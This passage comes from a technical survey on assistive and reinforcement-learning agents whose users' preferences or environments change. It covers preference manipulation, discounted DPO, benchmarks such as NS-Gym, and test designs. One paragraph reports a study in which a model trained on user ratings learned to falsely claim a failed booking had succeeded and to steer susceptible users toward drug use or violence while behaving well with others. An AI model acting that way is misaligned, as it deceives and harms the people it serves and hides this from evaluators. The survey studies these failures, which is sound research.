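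An assistant that scores every outcome by a person's initial preferences can still have an incentive to influence that person. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek most wants to be a poet, although he would hate the life. An assistant that maximises reward under his initial preferences motivates him to become a poet and keeps him at it, however unhappy he gets.

Shortening the planning horizon does not reliably help either. It would stop the parcel robot, which needs 13 trips to profit. But clickbait raises engagement immediately and reduces trust only later, so a system that plans only one step ahead will choose it. A longer horizon would include the loss of trust.

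ParetoUD (Pareto-efficient and unambiguously desirable) is the most cautious proposal. In the parcel example, it accepts delivery to either room only because a parcel in the wrong room is worth 0, no worse than no delivery. If a wrong delivery did more harm than a right one did good, any mixture of trips would leave at least one of the two selves worse off than if the robot did nothing, so the robot would have to stay in the hall.

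Carroll and colleagues conclude that every objective either risks undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. They use tiny examples and assume full knowledge of how preferences change, so their results prove that each objective can fail but do not show how often it would. They also assume that it is possible to know what would have happened without the agent, which is hard when someone has used the system for years.

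### What followed

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether language models learn such influence. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. When a booking tool failed, the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip. In therapy-like conversations, it learned to encourage drug use or violence when the user would reward that. Even when only 2 per cent of users were susceptible, it learned to recognise and manipulate them while behaving properly with the rest. Adding safety data to the training, or having another model filter out bad conversations, helped only partly and sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

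Other language models played the users. The susceptible users had backgrounds that suggested they were gullible, which may have made them easier to spot than susceptible people in real life. The small share of susceptible users still matters, because the harm to them would barely show in an average over all users.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, reply to Carroll and colleagues directly. They object that inaction always satisfies ParetoUD, so the criterion would probably recommend it in many real situations. In their view influence is unavoidable, and designers should limit how a system may change someone. They divide preferences into short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values, and propose constraints such as

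$$\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^t D_{\text{coh}}(\theta_t, s_t) \le \varepsilon_{\text{coh}}$$

where $D_{\text{coh}}$ measures how much these layers conflict at time $t$ and $\varepsilon_{\text{coh}}$ is the conflict allowed in total. Another constraint requires that the person, looking back at the end, does not regret what happened. Taken alone, it has the weakness of final reward, since the recipient who now likes room A has no regrets. The proposal therefore depends on its further limits on manipulation, and someone still has to choose the tolerances.

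### Preferences that drift without the agent's influence

The problem is easier when the assistant cannot influence how a person's preferences change. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) lets the preferences change in every round but fixes the whole sequence before play begins, so the assistant faces only the familiar problem of outdated data.

Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, address it for language models. They start from direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fine-tunes a model on pairs of answers where a person preferred one to the other. Their version, NS-DPO, discounts old pairs and minimises

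$$-\sum_i \gamma^{\,T-t_i-1}\,\log \sigma\!\left(\tau\log\frac{\pi(a_i \mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_i \mid x_i)}-\tau\log\frac{\pi(a_i' \mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_i' \mid x_i)}\right)$$

For prompt $x_i$, someone preferred answer $a_i$ to $a_i'$ at time $t_i$, and $T$ is the present. Each answer has a ratio, its probability under the model $\pi$ divided by its probability under the original model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The loss falls as the preferred answer's ratio grows compared with the rejected answer's. The logistic function $\sigma$ turns the difference between the log ratios into a probability, and $\tau$ sets how closely $\pi$ stays to the original. Setting $\gamma = 1$ gives ordinary DPO, while with $\gamma = 0.95$ a pair loses half its weight in about 14 time steps.

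Regret here means the expected reward that the trained model loses under today's preferences, compared with the best model. For a simplified class of models, it is at most of order

$$d\,B_T^{1/2}\,n^{-1/4}$$

where $d$ is the number of parameters, $B_T$ the variation budget of the preferences and $n$ the number of pairs. For a fixed budget, halving the bound takes 16 times as much data, compared with four times in standard stationary problems. The best discount, $\gamma = 1-\sqrt{B_T/(dT)}$, requires knowing the budget.

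In the main experiments, the team fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-chat on data with artificial drift. In one dataset, the labels switched from one automatic judge to another after 50, 65 or 80 of the 100 time steps. NS-DPO predicted current preferences up to 20 per cent more accurately than standard methods when the switch was late and reversed most labels. When little or nothing changed, it did about as well as they did. When opinions moved gradually from those of the United States to those of Germany, Japan or Brazil, its accuracy exceeded 60 per cent, compared with about 55 per cent for the standard methods. Adding the date to the prompt hardly helped. In a third dataset, the researchers calculated the discount from the true time of the change, which a real developer would not know.

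*Overcoming State Inertia* (2025) applies the same idea within a conversation, building a decay over time into preference optimisation for dialogues with many turns.

Discounting older answers assumes that a new answer reflects a new preference. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked 404 people over three to five sessions which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. On average, people changed their answer to a repeated question 6 to 20 per cent of the time, more often when the choice was hard. Some seemed to be settling on a simpler rule, while others may have been tired or inattentive. Keswani and colleagues argue that choices alone cannot show why someone answered differently. Discounting suits real changes of mind, but if a person's preferences never change and their answers vary only through noise, a discount of 0.95 makes an average over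 100 time steps about as precise as a plain average over 39.

The change may also be missing from recent data. In *HorizonBench*, Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026) followed 160 people for 13 weeks and found that 17.5 per cent of planned life events were accompanied by large shifts in several related preferences, though some of these shifts may be noise. They then generated six-month chat histories in which simulated users mention such an event without stating their new preference at that point. For example, one user who liked Socratic discussion wants direct advice after becoming a chief executive.

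All 25 language models in the main test chose the outdated preference more often than they would have if their errors were evenly spread, but the excess was modest. On average, the outdated preference made up 29 per cent of wrong answers, compared with an expected 25. Keeping only the ten most recent turns lowered the best model's accuracy on changed preferences from 52 to 43 per cent. In a separate test, adding one sentence in which the user stated the change raised GPT-6 Astra's accuracy by 22 points and Gemini 4 Argon's by 11.

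### A partner's strategy as a hidden parameter

Sometimes the person's goal is clear and only their strategy is hidden. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* treats a partner's strategy as a hidden parameter in a version of Overcooked, a game where two players cook and deliver meals together. An encoder compresses recorded play by many artificial agents into vectors, and a clustering algorithm groups these into $K$ strategies. The coordinating agent then learns how best to respond to each strategy.

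During play, every cluster predicts the partner's next action. The agent updates the weight $w_c$ of each cluster with

$$\tilde w_c \propto w_c\, e^{-\eta \ell_c}, \qquad w_c \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,\tilde w_c + \frac{\alpha}{K}$$

where $\ell_c$ is the cluster's surprise at what the partner did and $\eta$ the learning rate. With $\eta = 1$, this is a Bayes filter for a partner who picks a strategy afresh with probability $\alpha$ at each step. The second formula keeps every weight above zero, so the agent can notice a switch. When the researchers replaced the partner halfway through an episode, a version without this formula failed to update and earned less.

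In a study with 119 people, the agent's teams scored significantly higher than those of two competing agents. With artificial partners, it scored lower than a simpler agent (57 against 79 in each agent's best case) in one kitchen that forces a strict division of labour. The paper attributes this to training with many unskilled partners, because the agent seldom earned any reward with them in that kitchen.

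The agent's influence on its partner is less of a worry here because both players want the same meals delivered. Each simulated partner also keeps one strategy for a whole training episode, so the agent cannot learn how to change it.

### Whether to track, ask or leave alone

A preference that changes for outside reasons is safe to track when the evidence is clear and mistakes do little harm. If the recipient moves to another office and says so, the robot should deliver there.

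When the evidence is unclear, the robot can ask. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026), an assistant asks only if the expected value of acting on the answer, minus the cost of the question, exceeds the value of acting now. Suppose both floors are dry and the robot is 80 per cent sure that the recipient wants B. Acting now is worth $0.8 \times 0.770 = 0.616$, so a question is worthwhile if it costs less than 0.154. If the recipient can correct a mistake at an average cost of 0.3, acting now is worth $0.770 - 0.2 \times 0.3 = 0.710$, so the question must cost less than 0.06.

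In simulated household tasks, this method satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of preferences, compared with 44 per cent for a model fine-tuned to ask clarifying questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions as that model. It assumes that the user's intention stays fixed during the conversation. Asking also cannot reveal whether the agent itself influenced a preference, because the recipient who has got used to room A will sincerely answer "A". The robot therefore has to ask before it starts delivering to A.

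If the agent's actions could shift the person's preference, the agent should not count the shift as a gain. One way to ensure this is to score each plan entirely by the person's present preferences and update those preferences only between plans. The parcel robot would then keep delivering to B, but would switch if the recipient asked for A. This method removes the direct reward for changing people's preferences. It does not prevent side effects, as Derek's case shows, and an agent that has already changed someone's preference will keep serving the new one.

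No such rule settles a conflict between two sincere requests. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, and later asks it to order some. The assistant knows both preferences exactly, so better inference would not help. A designer can at least have the assistant ask Alice, when she makes the first request, whether she wants to be able to cancel it later, and how.

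## Testing whether an agent has adapted

An agent that ignores a change can still earn a good average return. If the parcel robot knows its goal and the floor is wet half the time, it earns 0.590 per parcel by always taking the long route. That is 87 per cent of the 0.680 it could earn if it always knew whether the floor was wet. If the floor were wet 80 per cent of the time, the share would be 94 per cent.

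A robot that tries to track the floor may score no better than one that does not. A robot that always chose the wrong route would earn 0.457, so one that identifies the floor correctly 60 per cent of the time also earns 0.590. Average return therefore does not distinguish a robot that needs a context estimate from one that needs a more accurate estimate.

Some published test tasks have the same weakness. In Forked RiverSwim, a task in *DARLING* (2026), an agent can travel to either of two distant endpoints. One gives a reward of 1 and the other 0.95, and the two rewards swap from time to time. If both phases last equally long, an agent that always goes to the same endpoint collects 97.5 per cent of the best endpoint reward.

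Training can produce such fixed habits. *Connect the Dots* (2026) analyses a problem with two contexts and two actions, and proves that a basic policy-gradient algorithm learns to use the context if the training tasks are balanced enough. If one action is best too often, the agent develops a general preference for it and does poorly when the mix of tasks changes. A test should therefore give each context equal weight, even if some are rare in use.

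The test should also include the best fixed policy as a baseline. In *Offline Policy Evaluation as a decision support tool for designing Adaptive Experiments* (2026), the best adaptive policies scored well even when the agents had no information to adapt to, because they found the better of the available options. A fixed policy would have been enough in that case. The adaptive policies clearly beat the fixed ones only when the best option differed between categories.

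### Measuring what happens around a change

Run and Ding recommend reporting the whole curve of returns before, during and after a change. Suppose the tiles are dry for 20 deliveries, wet for 20 and dry again for 20. A tracking robot needs 3 deliveries to react when the tiles get wet and 8 when they dry. The table gives expected values, ignoring any test trips.

| Measurement | Tracking robot | Always the long route | Oracle |
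|---|---|---|---|
| Average return | 0.673 | 0.590 | 0.710 |
| Average return in the 5 deliveries after the tiles get wet | 0.431 | 0.590 | 0.590 |
| Deliveries to recover after the tiles get wet | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Deliveries to recover after the tiles dry | 8 | Never | 0 |
| Dynamic regret over 60 deliveries | 2.2 | 7.2 | 0 |

If the test included only the change from dry to wet, the robot that tracks nothing would look perfect. The test therefore needs to include every change in both directions.

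For recovery time, Run and Ding propose the formula

$$T_{\text{rec}}=\min\Big\{k\ge 0:\ \frac1w\sum_{i=0}^{w-1}J_{\tau+k+i}\ \ge\ \alpha\,\frac1w\sum_{i=0}^{w-1}J^{*}_{\tau+k+i}\Big\}$$

Here $\tau$ is the time of the change, $J$ is the agent's return and $J^*$ is the oracle's. The agent counts as recovered once its average return over $w$ steps reaches a fraction $\alpha$ of the oracle's. The table uses $w=1$ and $\alpha=0.9$. The threshold $\alpha$ must be higher than the fraction the best fixed policy can reach. With $\alpha=0.75$, for example, the robot that always takes the long route would count as recovered as soon as the tiles dried, because it earns 77 per cent of what the oracle earns on a dry floor.

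*A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates immediate generalisation from adaptation, which a single curve can mix up. To measure immediate generalisation, the tester must record the first result after a change before the agent learns from any new experience. Later results measure adaptation. If an agent fails to reach its target within the test period, the framework records it as unrecovered. Leaving such runs out of the average recovery time would make the agent seem to recover faster than it does.

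The framework also compares the agent's mean return before and after the change. This comparison needs to be read alongside the oracle's result, because when the tiles get wet, even the oracle's return falls by 0.179, while the return of a robot that always takes the long route does not fall.

Dynamic regret avoids this problem but requires knowing the best policy's return in each context. In a simulator, one can estimate this return by training a separate agent in each context until it stops improving.

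All these measurements need many runs. A delivery by the short route earns either 0.81 or nothing, so on wet tiles it takes about 63 runs to estimate the expected return at one point of the curve with a standard error of 0.05. The spread between runs also matters, because the average may not describe any individual run. After an unlucky fall, for example, one robot may avoid the tiles for good while another recovers within days.

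A control group can show how much of a drop in performance is due to outdated experience. *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (2026) tested 20 models in 18 environments with 26 changes, and scored each task with and without the agent's accumulated experience. The difference between the two scores measures the benefit of experience. This benefit fell by 36.6 points after a change to tools and by 36.0 after a structural change. By the fourth task after the change, it was within 0.2 points of its old level for structural changes but still 8.7 points below it for tool changes. Testing only the first task would have made the two kinds of change look equally harmful.

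### Stale evidence, old contexts and false alarms

To measure sensitivity to stale context, Run and Ding compare an agent's return in two otherwise identical situations:

$$S_{\text{stale}} = J(\text{valid evidence}) - J(\text{valid and stale evidence})$$

Suppose the robot has data from 10 crossings of the wet floor, 4 of them safe. It estimates the chance of a safe crossing at 0.4 and takes the long route. The tester then adds data from 30 crossings of the dry floor, 29 of them safe. If the robot averages all 40 crossings, its estimate rises to 33 out of 40, or 0.825, and it takes the short route. Its expected return drops from 0.590 to 0.324, so its sensitivity is 0.266.

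Run and Ding recommend two further versions, one without any evidence and one where an oracle has removed all evidence from before the change. The stale evidence should be convincing, for example a record of high returns under the old conditions, because weak evidence is too easy to ignore. Another test is to vary the amount of old evidence while keeping the new evidence the same. If recovery takes longer when there is more old evidence, the old evidence is outweighing the new.

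An agent can pass these tests by forgetting everything quickly, so the schedule must also return to an earlier context. If the tiles go from dry to wet, back to dry and then to wet again, an agent with a useful memory should recover faster the second time they become wet, while one that only forgets will take about as long as it did the first time.

False alarms are easiest to count in a long run where nothing changes. The table shows the trade-off for a robot that switches to the long route after a set number of falls in a row.

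| Falls in a row before switching | False alarms per 1,000 crossings of dry tiles | Average crossings before switching on wet tiles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 2.4 | 4.4 |
| 3 | 0.12 | 9.1 |

The share of correct alarms also depends on how often changes occur. If the tiles get wet once in every 1,000 crossings, only about three in ten alarms are correct for a robot that switches after two falls. A detector tested with frequent changes will therefore seem more reliable than it would be where changes are rare.

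Some changes are invisible to an agent until it does something different. Nguyen and Huynh (2026), in *Diagnose, Recover, Certify*, consider a robot with a weakened motor that its current task never uses. Its data are then exactly what an undamaged robot would produce, so no amount of waiting reveals the fault. Their agent makes a limited number of test movements before it learns its next task. It works out which motor has changed, estimates how much strength is left and then, for each possible task, either offers a corrected policy or declines. It accepts a task only if a cautious lower bound on its return is high enough:

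$$L=\hat\mu-\sqrt{\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}}\;\hat\sigma$$

Here $\hat\mu$ and $\hat\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the predicted return, and $\alpha$ is the accepted risk that the true return is lower than the bound. At a risk of 5 per cent, the bound lies 4.4 standard deviations below the mean. An agent this cautious could avoid all failures by declining every task, so Nguyen and Huynh also measure how many tasks it accepts and the cost of its test movements.

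Most of these measurements are still uncommon. Run and Ding say that work on stationary tasks usually treats dynamic regret as secondary or omits it, and that researchers often don't measure recovery time and rarely test sensitivity to stale context. They also find few tests of what happens when the meaning of an agent's commands changes while its memory still contains old commands. Researchers rarely measure whether the written lessons stored by language-model agents remain valid after preferences, tools or rewards change.

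### NS-Gym

*NS-Gym* (Keplinger, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is a toolkit for building such tests. It adds changes to environments from Gymnasium, a widely used software library. The environments include classic control problems such as CartPole, three grid worlds, and simulated robots such as Half-Cheetah and Ant. For each parameter, a scheduler determines when it changes and an update function determines how, so the designer can combine, say, random times with steady growth. Agents train and plan in a fixed version of the environment and are then tested in the changing one.

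The designer also chooses what to tell the agent about a change. The designer can tell it nothing, which parameter has changed, or both the parameter and the size of the change. An agent that plans can also receive a model of the environment. If the agent is told the size of the change, this model matches the current environment but does not include future changes. Otherwise, the model matches the original environment.

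Keplinger and colleagues tested six algorithms. MCTS plans by simulating many sequences of actions, and AlphaZero guides a similar search with a trained network. DDQN is a form of deep Q-learning that does not plan. PAMCTS combines search results with an old policy's values, and ADA-MCTS learns the new dynamics while acting cautiously. RATS, developed by Lecarpentier and Rachelson, plans for the worst case.

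The table shows mean rewards after a single change, first when the agent was not notified of the change and then when it was. In the grid worlds, the probability of moving in the intended direction changed to 0.6. In CartPole, the mass of the pole rose from 0.1 to the value shown. PAMCTS gave equal weight to the search and the old policy.

| Environment | MCTS | AlphaZero | DDQN | PAMCTS | ADA-MCTS | RATS |
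|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | −0.18 / −0.32 | 0.58 / 0.80 | −0.78 / −0.80 | 0.46 / 0.30 | −0.16 / – | 0.05 / 0.30 |
| FrozenLake | 0.25 / 0.31 | 0.25 / 0.21 | 0.66 / 0.47 | 0.33 / 0.28 | 0.56 / – | 0.88 / 0.86 |
| CliffWalking | −1,217 / −1,163 | 7 / 0 | −1,018 / −246 | −375 / −496 | −1,020 / – | −315 / −401 |
| CartPole, mass 1.0 | 601 / 634 | 441 / 231 | 136 / 93 | 120 / 123 | – | – |
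| CartPole, mass 1.5 | 641 / 679 | 273 / 902 | 139 / 231 | 118 / 124 | – | – |

No algorithm performed best in every environment. AlphaZero did best on Bridge and CliffWalking, while RATS, which plans cautiously, did best on FrozenLake, where one wrong step ends the episode.

Keplinger and colleagues conclude that notifications generally help, but their single-change results give this little support. Across all the settings they tested, and counting three versions of PAMCTS separately, the mean was higher with notification in 34 of 75 comparisons, lower in 37 and equal in 4. Many of the differences are small compared with the random variation. Notification made a large difference in CartPole when the pole became heavier at every step. In that setting, the version of PAMCTS that relied mostly on search earned 1,392 with notification and 109 without. Knowing about a change evidently helps only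 if the agent can use that knowledge to choose better actions in time.

These benchmarks leave much of adaptation untested. The single change came right after the first action, so there was no earlier performance to compare with. The results are mean rewards per episode, with no recovery times. NS-Gym varies only parameters that affect the dynamics, so testing a changing goal requires additional code.

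### Other benchmarks since 2025

Several later test environments fill some of these gaps. *Demonstration-Guided Continual Reinforcement Learning in Dynamic Environments* (2025) uses a simple navigation task with one version that moves only the goal and another that moves only the puddles the agent must avoid. DARLING has rooms with a fixed layout where only the rewards change, either at random times or gradually. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (2026) adds safety costs to tests with damaged Half-Cheetah and Ant robots, so testers can see whether an agent recovers its reward by taking more risks. The 2026 volume of RLJ, a reinforcement learning journal, includes two testbeds for continual learning, Forager and a version of the game Agar.io.

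None of these replaces a test built for factorised agents, which must vary the reward and the dynamics both separately and together.

### A test plan for a factorised agent

The parcel robot's building with three rooms and four floor conditions is large enough for such a test. Four comparison agents should face the same sequences of changes:

- *An oracle*, which receives the true goal and floor condition.
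- *A forgetting baseline*, which uses the same learning algorithm with a sliding window and no context. The tester should tune the window as carefully as the factorised agent's settings.
- *A single-vector baseline*, with one context vector as long as the two separate ones together. It needs the same data and labels, since otherwise the labels might explain any difference.
- *The best fixed policy*, which shows how much an agent can earn without adapting.

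It is also useful to compare the agent with two partial oracles, one that knows only the goal and one that knows only the floor. With two rooms and two floor conditions, all equally common, knowing only the floor raises the robot's average from 0.295 to 0.340, while knowing only the goal raises it to 0.590. An agent that scores 0.590 when both factors vary may therefore have followed the goal perfectly and ignored the floor.

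The test then consists of eight parts:

1. Nothing changes. Count the false alarms.
2. Only the goal changes.
3. Only the floor changes, in both directions.
4. Both change, sometimes together and sometimes apart. Independent random draws should determine the two factors, so that neither reveals the other, as happened when one sine wave drove both in the FANS-RL experiments.
5. The robot delivers to C over damp tiles. Its training included C with other floor conditions and damp tiles with other goals, but never this combination. The first results, before any further learning, matter most.
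6. An earlier combination returns after a long absence.
7. Stale evidence from another floor enters the robot's memory.
8. A kind of change absent from training occurs, such as gusts of wind that push the robot sideways. *Online Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Echo State Networks for Non-Stationary Dynamics* (2026) used a similar test, training its cartpole agent without wind and then testing it with winds of varying strength.

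The change times should be random and hidden. If the goal or floor has a 2 per cent chance of changing at each delivery, changes come every 50 deliveries on average, but the robot cannot learn a schedule. Some floor changes should happen during a trip. An agent that needs a list of possible change times, such as FANS-RL, should receive only a list that would be available in real use.

### Checking that the factors are separate

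High returns in all eight parts would still not prove that the reward factor contains only the goal. To test this directly, one can replace the reward factor $\theta^r$ with the value $\theta^{r\prime}$ that the agent inferred for another goal, keep everything else fixed and measure how far the predicted next states shift:

$$D=\mathbb{E}_{s,a}\Big[\text{KL}\big(p(s'\mid s,a,\theta^s,\theta^r)\,\|\,p(s'\mid s,a,\theta^s,\theta^{r\prime})\big)\Big]$$

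$D$ should be zero apart from numerical error. Suppose that replacing the reward factor for goal A with the one for goal B lowers the predicted chance of a safe crossing on dry tiles from 0.95 to 0.70. This is below the break-even point of 0.729, so the robot would take the long route whenever the goal was B and lose 0.179 per parcel. The reward predictions and the chosen room must still change, because a reward factor that affects nothing would also give a $D$ of zero.

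In FANS-RL, $D$ is zero by design, but the encoder could still put information about the goal into the dynamics factor. A second check therefore changes the environment instead of the representation. The tester moves the goal without changing the floor, lets the robot collect new evidence and checks whether the dynamics factor has stayed the same. Changing the floor while the goal stays fixed should likewise leave the reward factor unchanged.

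A third check combines the dynamics factor inferred for "A, wet" with the reward factor inferred for "B, dry". The model should then correctly predict what happens in "B, wet".

### Tracing a failure to a component

Each kind of failure points to a different part of the agent.

| What the tester observes | Where to look first |
|---|---|
| Low returns even with the true factors | Policy or planner |
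| Good returns with the true factors, low returns with inferred ones | Encoders, or too little evidence |
| Fast recovery only when told that a change has happened | Change detection |
| Many alarms when nothing changes | Detection threshold or assumed rate of change |
| The robot never finds out that the tiles have dried | Exploration |
| Large losses from stale evidence | Selection of evidence |
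| No faster recovery when an old context returns | Memory |
| Good results when one factor changes, poor results when both do | Separation of the factors by the encoders |
| Wrong predictions for the new combination, even with the true factors | Transition or reward model |
| Right predictions for the new combination, wrong actions | Policy or planner |
| Lasting errors in one state variable after a new kind of change | Masks that lack the necessary arrow |

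When several parts fail at once, the tester can replace their estimates with the oracle's information one at a time. Suppose the robot averages 0.60 per parcel when both factors vary between two values. It averages 0.61 when given the true goal, and 0.67 when given the true floor condition instead. Most of the loss comes from its estimate of the floor condition, and until that estimate improves, a better goal encoder would add at most about 0.01 per parcel.
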